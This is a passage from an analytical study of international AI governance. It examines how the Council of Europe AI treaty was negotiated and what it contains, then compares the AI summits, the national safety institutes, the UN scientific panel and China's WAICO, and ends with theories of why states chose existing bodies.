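The study committee that the ministers set up in 2019 spent two years working out whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was already pressing for one. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page on which the non-profit CAIDP followed the talks, quotes a 2020 resolution in which the Assembly warned that soft law and self-regulation had "proven so far not sufficient" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The study committee finished its final paper in December 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over and first met in Rome in April 2022.

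On 30 June 2022, the member states' representatives told the new committee to "proceed speedily" with a legally binding text that would focus on general principles and be open to countries outside the Council of Europe. The chair's first draft is dated the same day. When OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, the members had already settled the treaty's subject, legal form and intended reach.

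ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the negotiations finish sooner either. CAIDP had expected the committee's work to lead to a binding document by 2023, but negotiators finished in March 2024. CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) still praised the "breakneck speed" of talks among an increasingly diverse group of states. Two years is short for a treaty negotiated by 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, but the members had asked for speed before ChatGPT existed.

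### What changed between the drafts

The chair's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was a restricted document that later leaked. The committee discussed a first draft in September 2022. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated 6 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release. Negotiators then gave the text three readings. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed the first reading in July, and another draft followed the second in December. The table's last column describes the version the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature.

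| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Not mentioned | Definition includes "text/sound/image generation" | Definition includes "content"; parties must have rules on identifying AI-generated content |
| Private companies | Covered, with additional requirements for public bodies | Covered, with some duties only for public bodies | Each party chooses how to deal with them |
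| National security | A ground for restricting some individual rights | Not named; restrictions need a "legitimate public interest" | Parties need not apply the treaty |
| Banned uses | A list, including social scoring and some biometric identification | No list | Each party assesses whether it needs any bans |
| Human review of decisions that affect rights | A right | A right | Not in the treaty |
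| Method for assessing risk | A model in an appendix, which parties had to follow | No appendix | No appendix |

The duty concerning AI-generated content is the part of the treaty most likely to reflect ChatGPT's influence, because neither early draft included such a duty. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty gives labels and watermarks as examples of ways to identify this content, and explains that people find it increasingly hard to distinguish from human work. Even for this duty, the evidence of ChatGPT's influence is mostly timing. Image generators had already become popular during 2022, and the preamble to the June 2022 draft named "information distortion" as a danger.

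Most of the other changes weakened the treaty. The first draft would have banned public authorities from using biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions. It would also have banned social scoring, in which an AI system rates people and the rating affects their access to essential services. Both bans had been removed by January 2023. ChatGPT is unlikely to have been the reason, since it was only five weeks old and governments had discussed a draft the previous September. The right to human review was still in the draft in January 2023. In the final version it appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a safeguard that governments should provide.

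Scientists, companies and politicians called for stricter control of AI during 2023, and the treaty would probably have become tougher if the negotiators had followed the public mood. They also left out the dangers that dominated that year's debate. According to the explanatory report, they took the G7's code of conduct into account and drew on the declaration from the British AI summit. But the treaty has no provisions on the most capable models, on help with building weapons, or on people losing control of AI. It applies the same general principles to a frontier model as to a program that sorts benefit claims.

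### What a party has to do

A framework convention sets general rules that later agreements can fill in. This one begins by requiring governments to keep the development and use of AI consistent with their human rights obligations, and to have measures that seek to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions and the courts.

Seven principles follow:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
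- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and data protection
- reliability
- safe innovation

The wording gets softer towards the end of the list. A party "shall" have measures to ensure accountability, but on reliability it need only take measures "as appropriate", and it is "called upon" to set up supervised environments for testing AI.

Most of the treaty's duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, and the measures can include administrative steps or non-binding guidance. The drafters wanted governments to apply existing human rights to AI and did not intend to create new ones.

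Suppose a city uses an AI system to screen applications for housing benefit. The treaty counts a city as a public authority, so all the treaty's duties apply. The national government must have rules for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks to people's rights. The rules must take account of how likely and how severe the harm is, and cover monitoring and documentation for as long as the city uses the system. Where appropriate, the city must also test the system before first use and after any significant change. According to the explanatory report, testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of the system.

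After the rejection, the family should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority. These remedies come closer to an enforceable right than anything in the OECD's principles, but they apply only if the system can "significantly" affect human rights and either made the decision or "substantially informed" it. Each party defines both terms, within the limits of its human rights law. A government could argue that a program that only puts applications in order for a human official does not substantially inform the result. If that argument held, the family could not rely on this article for an explanation.

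Parties must also seek to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to the explanatory report, this should cover chatbots on government websites, but not cases where the use of AI is obvious or where telling people would defeat the purpose, as in some police work. The January 2023 draft went further, giving people a right to know this and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person.

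The treaty's only requirement on bans is that each party assess whether it needs them for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment and finds no such uses has complied. The explanatory report recommends bans only where the risk is unacceptable, and suggests first looking for other ways to reduce the risk.

The treaty's strongest institutional requirement is that each party have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A government can give this job to an existing agency, such as a data protection authority or an equality body. The explanatory report also allows oversight functions inside government departments if they are sufficiently independent.

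International supervision is much weaker. Each party will report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments themselves, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Governments must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty sets up no court or inspectorate. People in the Council's member states can take human rights complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, as they could before the treaty.

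### An optional method for assessing risk

The June 2022 draft would have required parties to base their risk assessments on a model in an appendix and to set "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying systems that pose significant risks. After the appendix was dropped, the risk assessment method became a separate project. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* noted that the committee would keep working on a methodology after the ministers adopted the treaty.

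The committee adopted it in November 2024 under the name HUDERIA, a contraction of "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". It has four parts:

1. Assessors study the system, its purpose and its setting, and decide whether the risks justify a fuller assessment.
2. They identify the people whom the system could affect and consult them.
3. They judge each possible harm by its scale, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is.
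4. They draw up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms, including ways for people to seek redress.

The second step for the city's benefit system might involve talking to tenants' groups before the city buys the software. This could reveal problems that a technical test would miss, such as errors in handling applicants with irregular incomes.

HUDERIA is guidance, so a party to the treaty can adapt it or use another method. The explanatory report says the treaty's article on risk is meant to ensure a "uniform approach", but it also says that parties are best placed to make their own regulatory choices. Two governments could comply with the treaty while assessing the same product by different criteria and reaching opposite conclusions about its risks.

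### Companies, national security and the closed drafting group

In January 2023, as detailed negotiations began, the committee excluded civil society organisations from the group that would draft the text. CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials objected that they had contributed constructively for more than two years. Civil society groups also wrote to the committee's secretariat asking to at least observe the drafting sessions.

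The explanatory report is more favourable, stating that 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part in the negotiations "together with States". Both accounts can be true, because the organisations remained observers of the full committee while governments negotiated the wording in the drafting group. The committee also published several drafts, so outsiders could read and comment on the governments' wording, but they could not hear the arguments behind it.

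This secrecy makes it hard to establish what each government wanted. The explanatory report does not attribute positions to individual countries. Press reports at the time said that the United States, an observer state, had pushed hardest for the closed drafting group and for leaving private companies out of the treaty.

The dispute over whether the treaty should cover companies was still unresolved in the last months of the talks. Both early drafts covered AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". By January 2024, according to a Euractiv report listed by CAIDP, the EU was preparing to resist a carve-out for the private sector. It had just agreed an AI Act that regulates companies, so it had little reason to want an international standard that left them out. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had also called for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders".

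The compromise is in the first paragraph of Article 3. Under part (a), parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor running a city's benefit system. Under part (b), they must "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity, but can do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary. A government could arguably cite its support for the G7 code as part of how it meets this obligation.

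On national security, civil society lost more clearly. ECNL, a European non-profit that works on the law affecting civil society, represented other organisations in the committee. In July 2023, its *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reported on a joint statement opposing blanket exemptions for defence and national security. That September, civil society groups offered the negotiators two alternatives. The treaty could leave national security out altogether, or allow it only as a reason for restricting particular rights, where the restriction had a clear basis in law and was necessary and proportionate. The second option was close to what the chair had written in June 2022.

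Governments chose a broader exemption. A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether a spy agency or a private contractor carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. But they need not meet the duties that the treaty adds to existing human rights law, which cover risk assessment, remedies and independent oversight.

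Despite the national security exemption, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers systems built for both security and civilian purposes when they are used for civilian ones. The treaty, like every draft before it, excludes national defence entirely, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence from the organisation's work. The final text also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

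### Three answers on private companies

Each party must declare which option it has chosen for companies when it signs or ratifies. Three had done so by October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

Norway gave the simplest answer when it signed in September 2024, saying it would apply the principles and obligations in the treaty's main chapters to private actors. If a Norwegian bank used AI to refuse someone a loan, the government would have to ensure that the customer had much the same safeguards as someone refused by a public office, subject to the same thresholds.

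Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 but did not specify them, promising only that they would be consistent with the treaty's purpose. The declaration leaves unclear what a customer of a Ukrainian bank would be entitled to. Ukraine may end up with strict rules anyway, since it is a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt EU law to join.

The EU declared in May 2026 that it would apply the main chapters to companies that sell, supply or use AI in the EU "through the implementation of" its AI Act. This is formally the same choice Norway made, but the EU is treating a law it passed in 2024 as the way to meet its new obligation, though it adds that other EU laws may contribute. The bank's customer would have whatever protection EU law already provides. That protection is substantial, because the AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.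 It is less clear what the treaty adds for products on which the Act imposes few duties.

A party can change its declaration at any time, and the drafters expect governments that choose the looser option to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. Those governments must also report on what they do about the private sector, which gives other governments a chance to criticise them. The treaty has no procedure for rejecting a declaration as inadequate.

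### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

A government that signs a treaty shows that it supports the text and intends to consider joining. It is bound only once it has ratified the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and the treaty has entered into force. The Framework Convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. A fifth ratification on 10 December 2026, for example, would have brought the treaty into force on 1 April 2027.

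The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among the ten signatories that signed the treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026.

| Group | Number in the group | Signed | Ratified |
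|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members that belong to the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Non-member countries that joined the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 |

These figures come from the Dutch database as it stood on 23 October 2026. No further ratification appears to have followed by early December.

The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that headline, the EU had already signed, and the vote cleared the way for ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

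This ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, probably because EU law already binds them to agreements that the EU concludes. Unless that changes, the three will have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, which range from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine to Andorra and San Marino. The threshold is still low, since three small states with co-operative parliaments could provide three of the four missing ratifications.

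The delay also keeps out countries that did not help negotiate the treaty, such as India, Brazil and Kenya. They can join only once it is in force, by invitation and with every party's consent, even though the Council of Europe presents the treaty as global.

The United States signed the treaty under President Biden. As of October 2026 it was still listed as a signatory, but the Trump administration had neither ratified the treaty nor filed a declaration on private companies. Ratification looks unlikely. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His remark does not amount to a rejection of the Framework Convention, which gives no international body that kind of control, but it suggests that the administration would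 see little value in joining.

### Whether the concessions were worth making

In July 2023, well before the talks ended, a civil society statement published by the Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) asked the negotiators not to reduce rights established in other conventions to "mere principles". The final text partly justifies this concern, since it drops the explicit right to human review and lists principles that each government applies in its own way. However, the treaty expressly protects existing rights, so they remain in force.

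The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had representatives in the EU's negotiating delegation, but in March 2024 it expressed concern about the draft's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions, according to CAIDP. PACE warmly welcomed the finished draft, but its rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, proposed amendments.

The case for the compromise is that a stricter treaty would have been mostly European. The EU's 27 countries already had the AI Act, so the treaty could achieve most in countries without such a law, but only if their governments were willing to sign. The Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, stressed that the text had support from states on different continents. According to the adoption announcement, reproduced by CAIDP, flexibility on companies was "necessary because of the differences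 in legal systems around the world". As a further concession, federal countries can limit their obligations where their constitutions leave a subject to states or provinces. The legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the setting in which governments negotiated affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

The concessions have achieved little so far. Of the 11 non-member countries that joined the talks, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. None of the 11 has ratified the treaty or declared how it would treat private companies. The only government known to have used the looser option is that of Ukraine, a European country.

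That record covers only two years, and earlier Council of Europe treaties have spread slowly but widely. CAIDP notes that 56 countries have ratified the Council's 1981 data protection convention, more than the Council has members. Critics can reply that slow growth is a bigger problem for AI than it was for data protection, because the technology changes faster than governments ratify. Defenders have a good answer on the public sector, which Article 3(a) requires every party to cover. If Japan or Canada ratified, its government would have to provide for risk assessment, remedies and independent oversight whenever its agencies used AI in ways that could interfere with human rights, except in defence and national security.

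Governments would struggle to strengthen the treaty later. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so each new party adds a potential veto. A separate protocol would be easier because it would bind only the governments that ratify it, and the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. Willing countries could use a protocol to restore the bans from the 2022 draft, for instance, while the United States and others stayed with the original treaty.

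## New bodies started in the same years

After ChatGPT's release, the United Kingdom began a series of AI summits, and several governments set up institutes to test AI models. The United Nations created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). If these new initiatives had done most of the work, it would be wrong to say that existing bodies took up AI governance.

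*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments put AI on the agendas of existing organisations and, at the same time, built new frameworks for AI alone. It also notes that official texts describe AI as the start of a new era, which can justify either creating new rules and frameworks or renovating old ones.

### The summits

The United Kingdom announced its AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government needed other countries to attend, but it did not need a mandate from them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that the most general AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski).

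The United Kingdom and South Korea held the second AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland has offered to host one in 2027. The series has no charter, permanent staff or budget, so each host pays for its own summit and chooses the theme. France changed the title to the AI Action Summit, and India changed it to the AI Impact Summit. The United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, as did the United Kingdom, which had started the series.

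At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks defining when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The G7's code, issued seven months earlier, has no such limit. However, the companies set their own thresholds, and the summit did not assign anyone to check them.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British government provided the secretariat, and the first full edition came out in January 2025.

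### The safety institutes and their network

The British institute began with far more money than most international bodies working on AI. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Andrew Wyckoff estimated that a new international body would cost $5 million to $7 million a year, so the same sum would run one for more than fifteen years. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency founded in 1901. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024.

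Each institute is a new office of a national government. The British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In late 2024 they published the results of joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the four existing bodies tests models itself.

These offices co-ordinate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Ten countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul to work together on safety science. The network's first members were nine countries and the EU, and Kenya was the only African member. The network is not based on a treaty, and its members pay for their own institutes.

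That makes it quick to set up and easy to redirect. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned its American counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, less than five months after taking office. The network dropped "safety" that December and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The OECD could not have changed course so fast, because any member can block a new text.

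### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are new bodies within an existing organisation. The General Assembly decided to create them in the Pact for the Future, which it adopted on 22 September 2024. It agreed on their terms eleven months later, in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. UN staff support both bodies using existing resources.

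In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, with the United States voting against. They first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to human rights and the economy. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, governments may be too late to act on it. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, so he has led both new international reviews of AI science.

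The panel's standing will depend on whether governments try to influence it. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need advice that fits political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke writes that bodies that lose this balance "lose authority and wither".

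The dialogue is a recurring meeting. It opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society for two days, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) had set out beforehand. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

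### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only one of the four that would be an entirely new international organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). It grew out of President Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

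Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that a ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members by 9 November. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as independent of the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing.

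Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO will have a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. WAICO's tasks include training, matching members that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and aligning national strategies and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI.

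Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. Under the agreement, the Council will set the amounts. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept money from companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. WAICO was still settling its leadership in the summer of 2026, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

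The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify it. The Russian outlet Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. No third country appears to have followed by early December, so WAICO did not yet legally exist. Magliveras worries about WAICO starting with only three members, because two would then be enough for a quorum. China and Russia could then take its first decisions by themselves.

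### Scoring old and new bodies on the same scale

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions shortly before the signing. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, coded public documents for each case on four main points:

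- Entry is the condition for joining, such as shared values, capability or location in a region.
- Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state.
- Orientation shows whether the founding text stresses sovereignty and development or rights and safety.
- Formal structure is a score out of five, with a point for each feature a case has: a published charter, a clear list of members, rules for voting, a secretariat and a budget.

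To calculate orientation, they scored the emphasis on each theme as 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Case | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing bodies** | | | | |
| OECD AI Principles | By capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| GPAI | By values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | By values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
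| Council of Europe treaty | By values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| **Newcomers** | | | | |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | 0.55 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Network of safety institutes | By values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |

The existing bodies average 3.75 points for formal structure, and the newcomers average 2.2. This fits the idea that older bodies had more structure in place when governments wanted action. The summits and the institutes' network also resemble the older bodies in orientation, so most of the Western newcomers repeated familiar priorities with less formal structure.

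Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill an empty position, as an organisation open to every state, with no test of values and with development as its main purpose. This conclusion depends partly on how they classify UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to all, has the top score for development and scores +1.0 on orientation. They place it near the centre because it is based on human rights. The orientation scale is also lopsided, since three themes raise the score and only two lower it. A balanced text that gave full weight to all five would therefore score +1.0 rather than zero.

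The structure scores are also open to question. The G7 gets three points out of five although it has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. WAICO gets one point, but that score is out of date because WAICO now has a charter, voting rules and a list of founding members. A strict coder would give it three points, and a coder who also counted the planned secretariat and budget would give it five, more than the OECD gets. WAICO has not begun work, however, and the scale measures what a body's documents provide for, which can be very different from what the body can do.

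Breadth has a similar weakness, because it reflects who may join rather than how many have joined. WAICO scores 1.00 with 38 founding members, while GPAI scores 0.50 with 46 countries. The researchers acknowledge that others might score some cases differently, and say they have not formally tested whether independent coders would agree.

They predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, set no political condition for entry, and share few members with GPAI. SESEC lists 37 WAICO members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD. Any state may apply under the agreement, but each application needs the Council's approval. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also in GPAI.

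All three predictions have held so far, but they were fairly safe because press reports had already indicated which regions China was inviting. The three countries in the overlap made up half of GPAI's non-OECD membership at the merger. Kenya belongs to WAICO, Japan's Friends Group and the network of safety institutes. Georgia, another WAICO member, signed the Council of Europe's treaty the day it opened for signature. Several governments evidently see no need to choose sides, although Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as the start of a second pole in AI governance.

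The coding provides little evidence about which bodies acted after ChatGPT's release. It uses the OECD's principles from 2019 and GPAI's founding statement from 2020, so it misses the later revision of the principles and GPAI's merger with the OECD. It also doesn't measure what each body produced, how quickly, or whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

### How far the claim survives

The claim that existing bodies did much of the work on AI governance is strongest for written rules. EU law contains the OECD's definition, the G7 wrote the code that companies report against, and the Council of Europe finished a treaty that regulates AI. The new bodies have nothing comparable in law. WAICO's agreement sets up an organisation and leaves any rules for later. The main exception is the Seoul pledge on intolerable risk, which went further than the G7's code on when a company should stop.

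The claim largely fails for technical work. Governments that wanted to know what a model could do set up and funded new institutes, and the summits commissioned the first major international review of the science of AI safety. The OECD and GPAI already had expert networks, but neither had a laboratory for testing frontier models.

Existing bodies were not always faster than new ones. The United Kingdom held its summit five months after announcing it, about as long as the G7 took to produce its code. The UN already had members, staff and meeting rooms, but its panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Assembly's decision. WAICO had to start with a treaty, which was still not in force 16 months after Li proposed the organization.

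The claim also depends on what counts as new. The American institute is part of an old agency, and the UN's panel belongs to an organisation founded in 1945. If both count as the work of existing bodies, the claim becomes much stronger but nearly impossible to disprove, because almost any new office belongs to an older organisation. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, by December 2026, governments had started several new forums and offices for AI, but no new treaty-based organisation was operating yet.

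## What the cases share and why states used existing bodies

The five cases differ most in the age of their mandates and in what the results can require of anyone.

| Case | Original mandate | Added after ChatGPT | Time to result | Legal force | New money or staff | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD revision | May 2019, with a review due in five years | Generated content, misinformation, ways to shut systems down | 5 years, with the definition six months earlier | None | None known | OECD members and other countries that adhere |
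| G7 code | May 2023 | The whole code | 5 months | None | None known | Any developer can follow it |
| Reporting Framework | March 2024 | The whole framework | 11 months | None | None known | At launch, organisations in OECD, GPAI or adhering countries |
| GPAI integration | June 2020, with a hosting agreement that ended in June 2024 | Projects on generative AI, begun before the merger | Under 4 months from decision to merger | None | Steadier funding through the OECD budget | Countries that adhere to the OECD Recommendation, if every member agrees |
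| Framework Convention | June 2022 | A duty on identifying AI-generated content | 23 months to adoption | Binds parties once in force | None known | Countries that negotiated it and the EU; others by invitation once it is in force |

After ChatGPT, these bodies most consistently added material on AI-generated content. The OECD added "content" to its definition, the G7 asked developers to help users identify AI-generated content, the OECD's questionnaire has a section on it, and the treaty requires governments to have rules on it. The GPAI merger is the exception because its members were settling a problem of money and management.

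The new voluntary texts came sooner than the treaty, which was still not in force in late 2026. None of the bodies gained the power to inspect or fine a developer, and GPAI is the only one whose finances are known to have changed.

The five cases are not independent tests, because the same governments were behind all of them. All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD and GPAI. Four are members of the Council of Europe, and the other three (Canada, Japan and the United States) joined its treaty talks. The habits of a few foreign ministries could therefore have produced much of the pattern. Because an existing body did the work in every case, the table can't show how often governments prefer existing bodies to new ones. It is more useful for testing explanations of why they used existing bodies in these cases.

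### The first venue that is good enough

The political scientists Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, offer a general theory of such choices, which they test on the history of trade. They assume that governments have limited foresight and accept the first arrangement that meets some minimum standard, even if a better one might exist. Governments work through four options in order:

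1. **Use** the body that obviously handles the problem. A new virus goes to the World Health Organization.
2. **Select** from several candidates. Canada, Mexico and the United States could take a trade dispute to their regional agreement or to the World Trade Organization.
3. **Change** the basic rules of an existing body, for example by revising its founding treaty. Small adjustments made in the course of ordinary work still count as use.
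4. **Create** a new institution. This is likeliest after a breakdown or a major crisis, such as the Second World War.

Jupille and colleagues expect using an existing institution to be the most common choice and creating a new one to be rare and slow. One of their examples is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the first international tribunals for commercial disputes. Merchants were calling for such a system by the mid-nineteenth century, but the courts did not open until 1876.

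By these definitions, the OECD revision and the Council of Europe's treaty count as use, since neither organisation altered its founding rules. The Reporting Framework also counts as use, because the G7 gave it to the OECD, which already did analysis for the group. The GPAI merger counts as change. The G7 code is closer to selection, because the European Union and the United States had announced a similar code through their own trade council.

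The merger is also the best evidence for the theory. GPAI's members first tried to renew the old hosting agreement. They compared an independent secretariat with a joint body only after that failed, and they chose the joint body, which needed no new host or legal basis. No comparable record is known for the other four cases. Without such a record, the theory is hard to test, because an analyst can always conclude that whatever governments chose must have been good enough for them.

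The new bodies fit the theory less well. The United Kingdom started a new series of AI summits although the OECD and the G7 were available. Governments had passed over capable organisations before. The academic website E-International Relations gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which states formed in 1989 to combat money laundering even though the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD already existed.

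One reason may be that some new bodies are easy to set up. *The supply of informal international governance* (Manulak and Snidal) reports that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations, which have no treaty or permanent staff, rose from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. A government that starts a summit series commits itself to little beyond the first meeting, so starting one can be easier than reforming an old organisation. The theory would fit AI better if it distinguished new informal forums from treaty-based organisations, which have been as slow to appear as Jupille and colleagues would expect.

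The national testing institutes are easier to explain. *How States Cooperate* (Tsingou, 2014) summarises the theory that states look beyond existing bodies when those bodies are inadequate, unwilling to take on an issue or unable to adapt. The existing bodies lacked the means to test advanced models, so governments that wanted tests had good reason to look elsewhere.

### Initiative from the organisations themselves

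Governments may have done less of the choosing than this theory implies. Geith, in *The Institutional Design of International Organizations in the Global Governance of AI*, writes that several institutions "have positioned themselves as key institutions" in the field. On this view, officials at these institutions saw AI as a growing subject and prepared their organisations to take it on.

The OECD's history before ChatGPT gives this some support. Its digital policy committee began discussing AI principles in 2016, well before most heads of government took an interest, and by 2021 its principles, observatory and expert network were in place. Governments rarely built separate bodies in those years. The main exceptions were GPAI and the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of American allies that the Pentagon first convened in September 2020. So when governments looked for a venue in 2023, the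 OECD was an obvious choice partly because of work its staff had already done.

This is a weaker claim than the claim that officials won particular tasks for themselves. It would be good evidence for the stronger claim if staff proposed a task before any member requested it and members then adopted the proposal with few changes. It would count against the stronger claim if members made the decision over the staff's objections.

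None of the five cases passes that test. The G7 has no permanent secretariat that could have done the promoting. At the Council of Europe, foreign ministers ordered the work on AI in 2019, and national parliamentarians were among the most vocal advocates of a treaty. The GPAI merger comes closest, since a secretariat housed at the OECD drafted the proposal, but a working group of members had set out the options, and members insisted on changes to the draft.

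Published decisions probably understate what the international bodies' own officials do. An OECD official could have informally suggested the Reporting Framework to a G7 delegation months before ministers requested it, and the ministers' declaration would look the same. Interviews with the people who drafted the request could show whether this happened.

Governments seem to give staff more freedom when nothing is binding. OECD staff run the questionnaire and the incident database from day to day. When the Council of Europe wrote duties that would bind states, governments took over the drafting and excluded civil society from it.

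### Agreement among similar states

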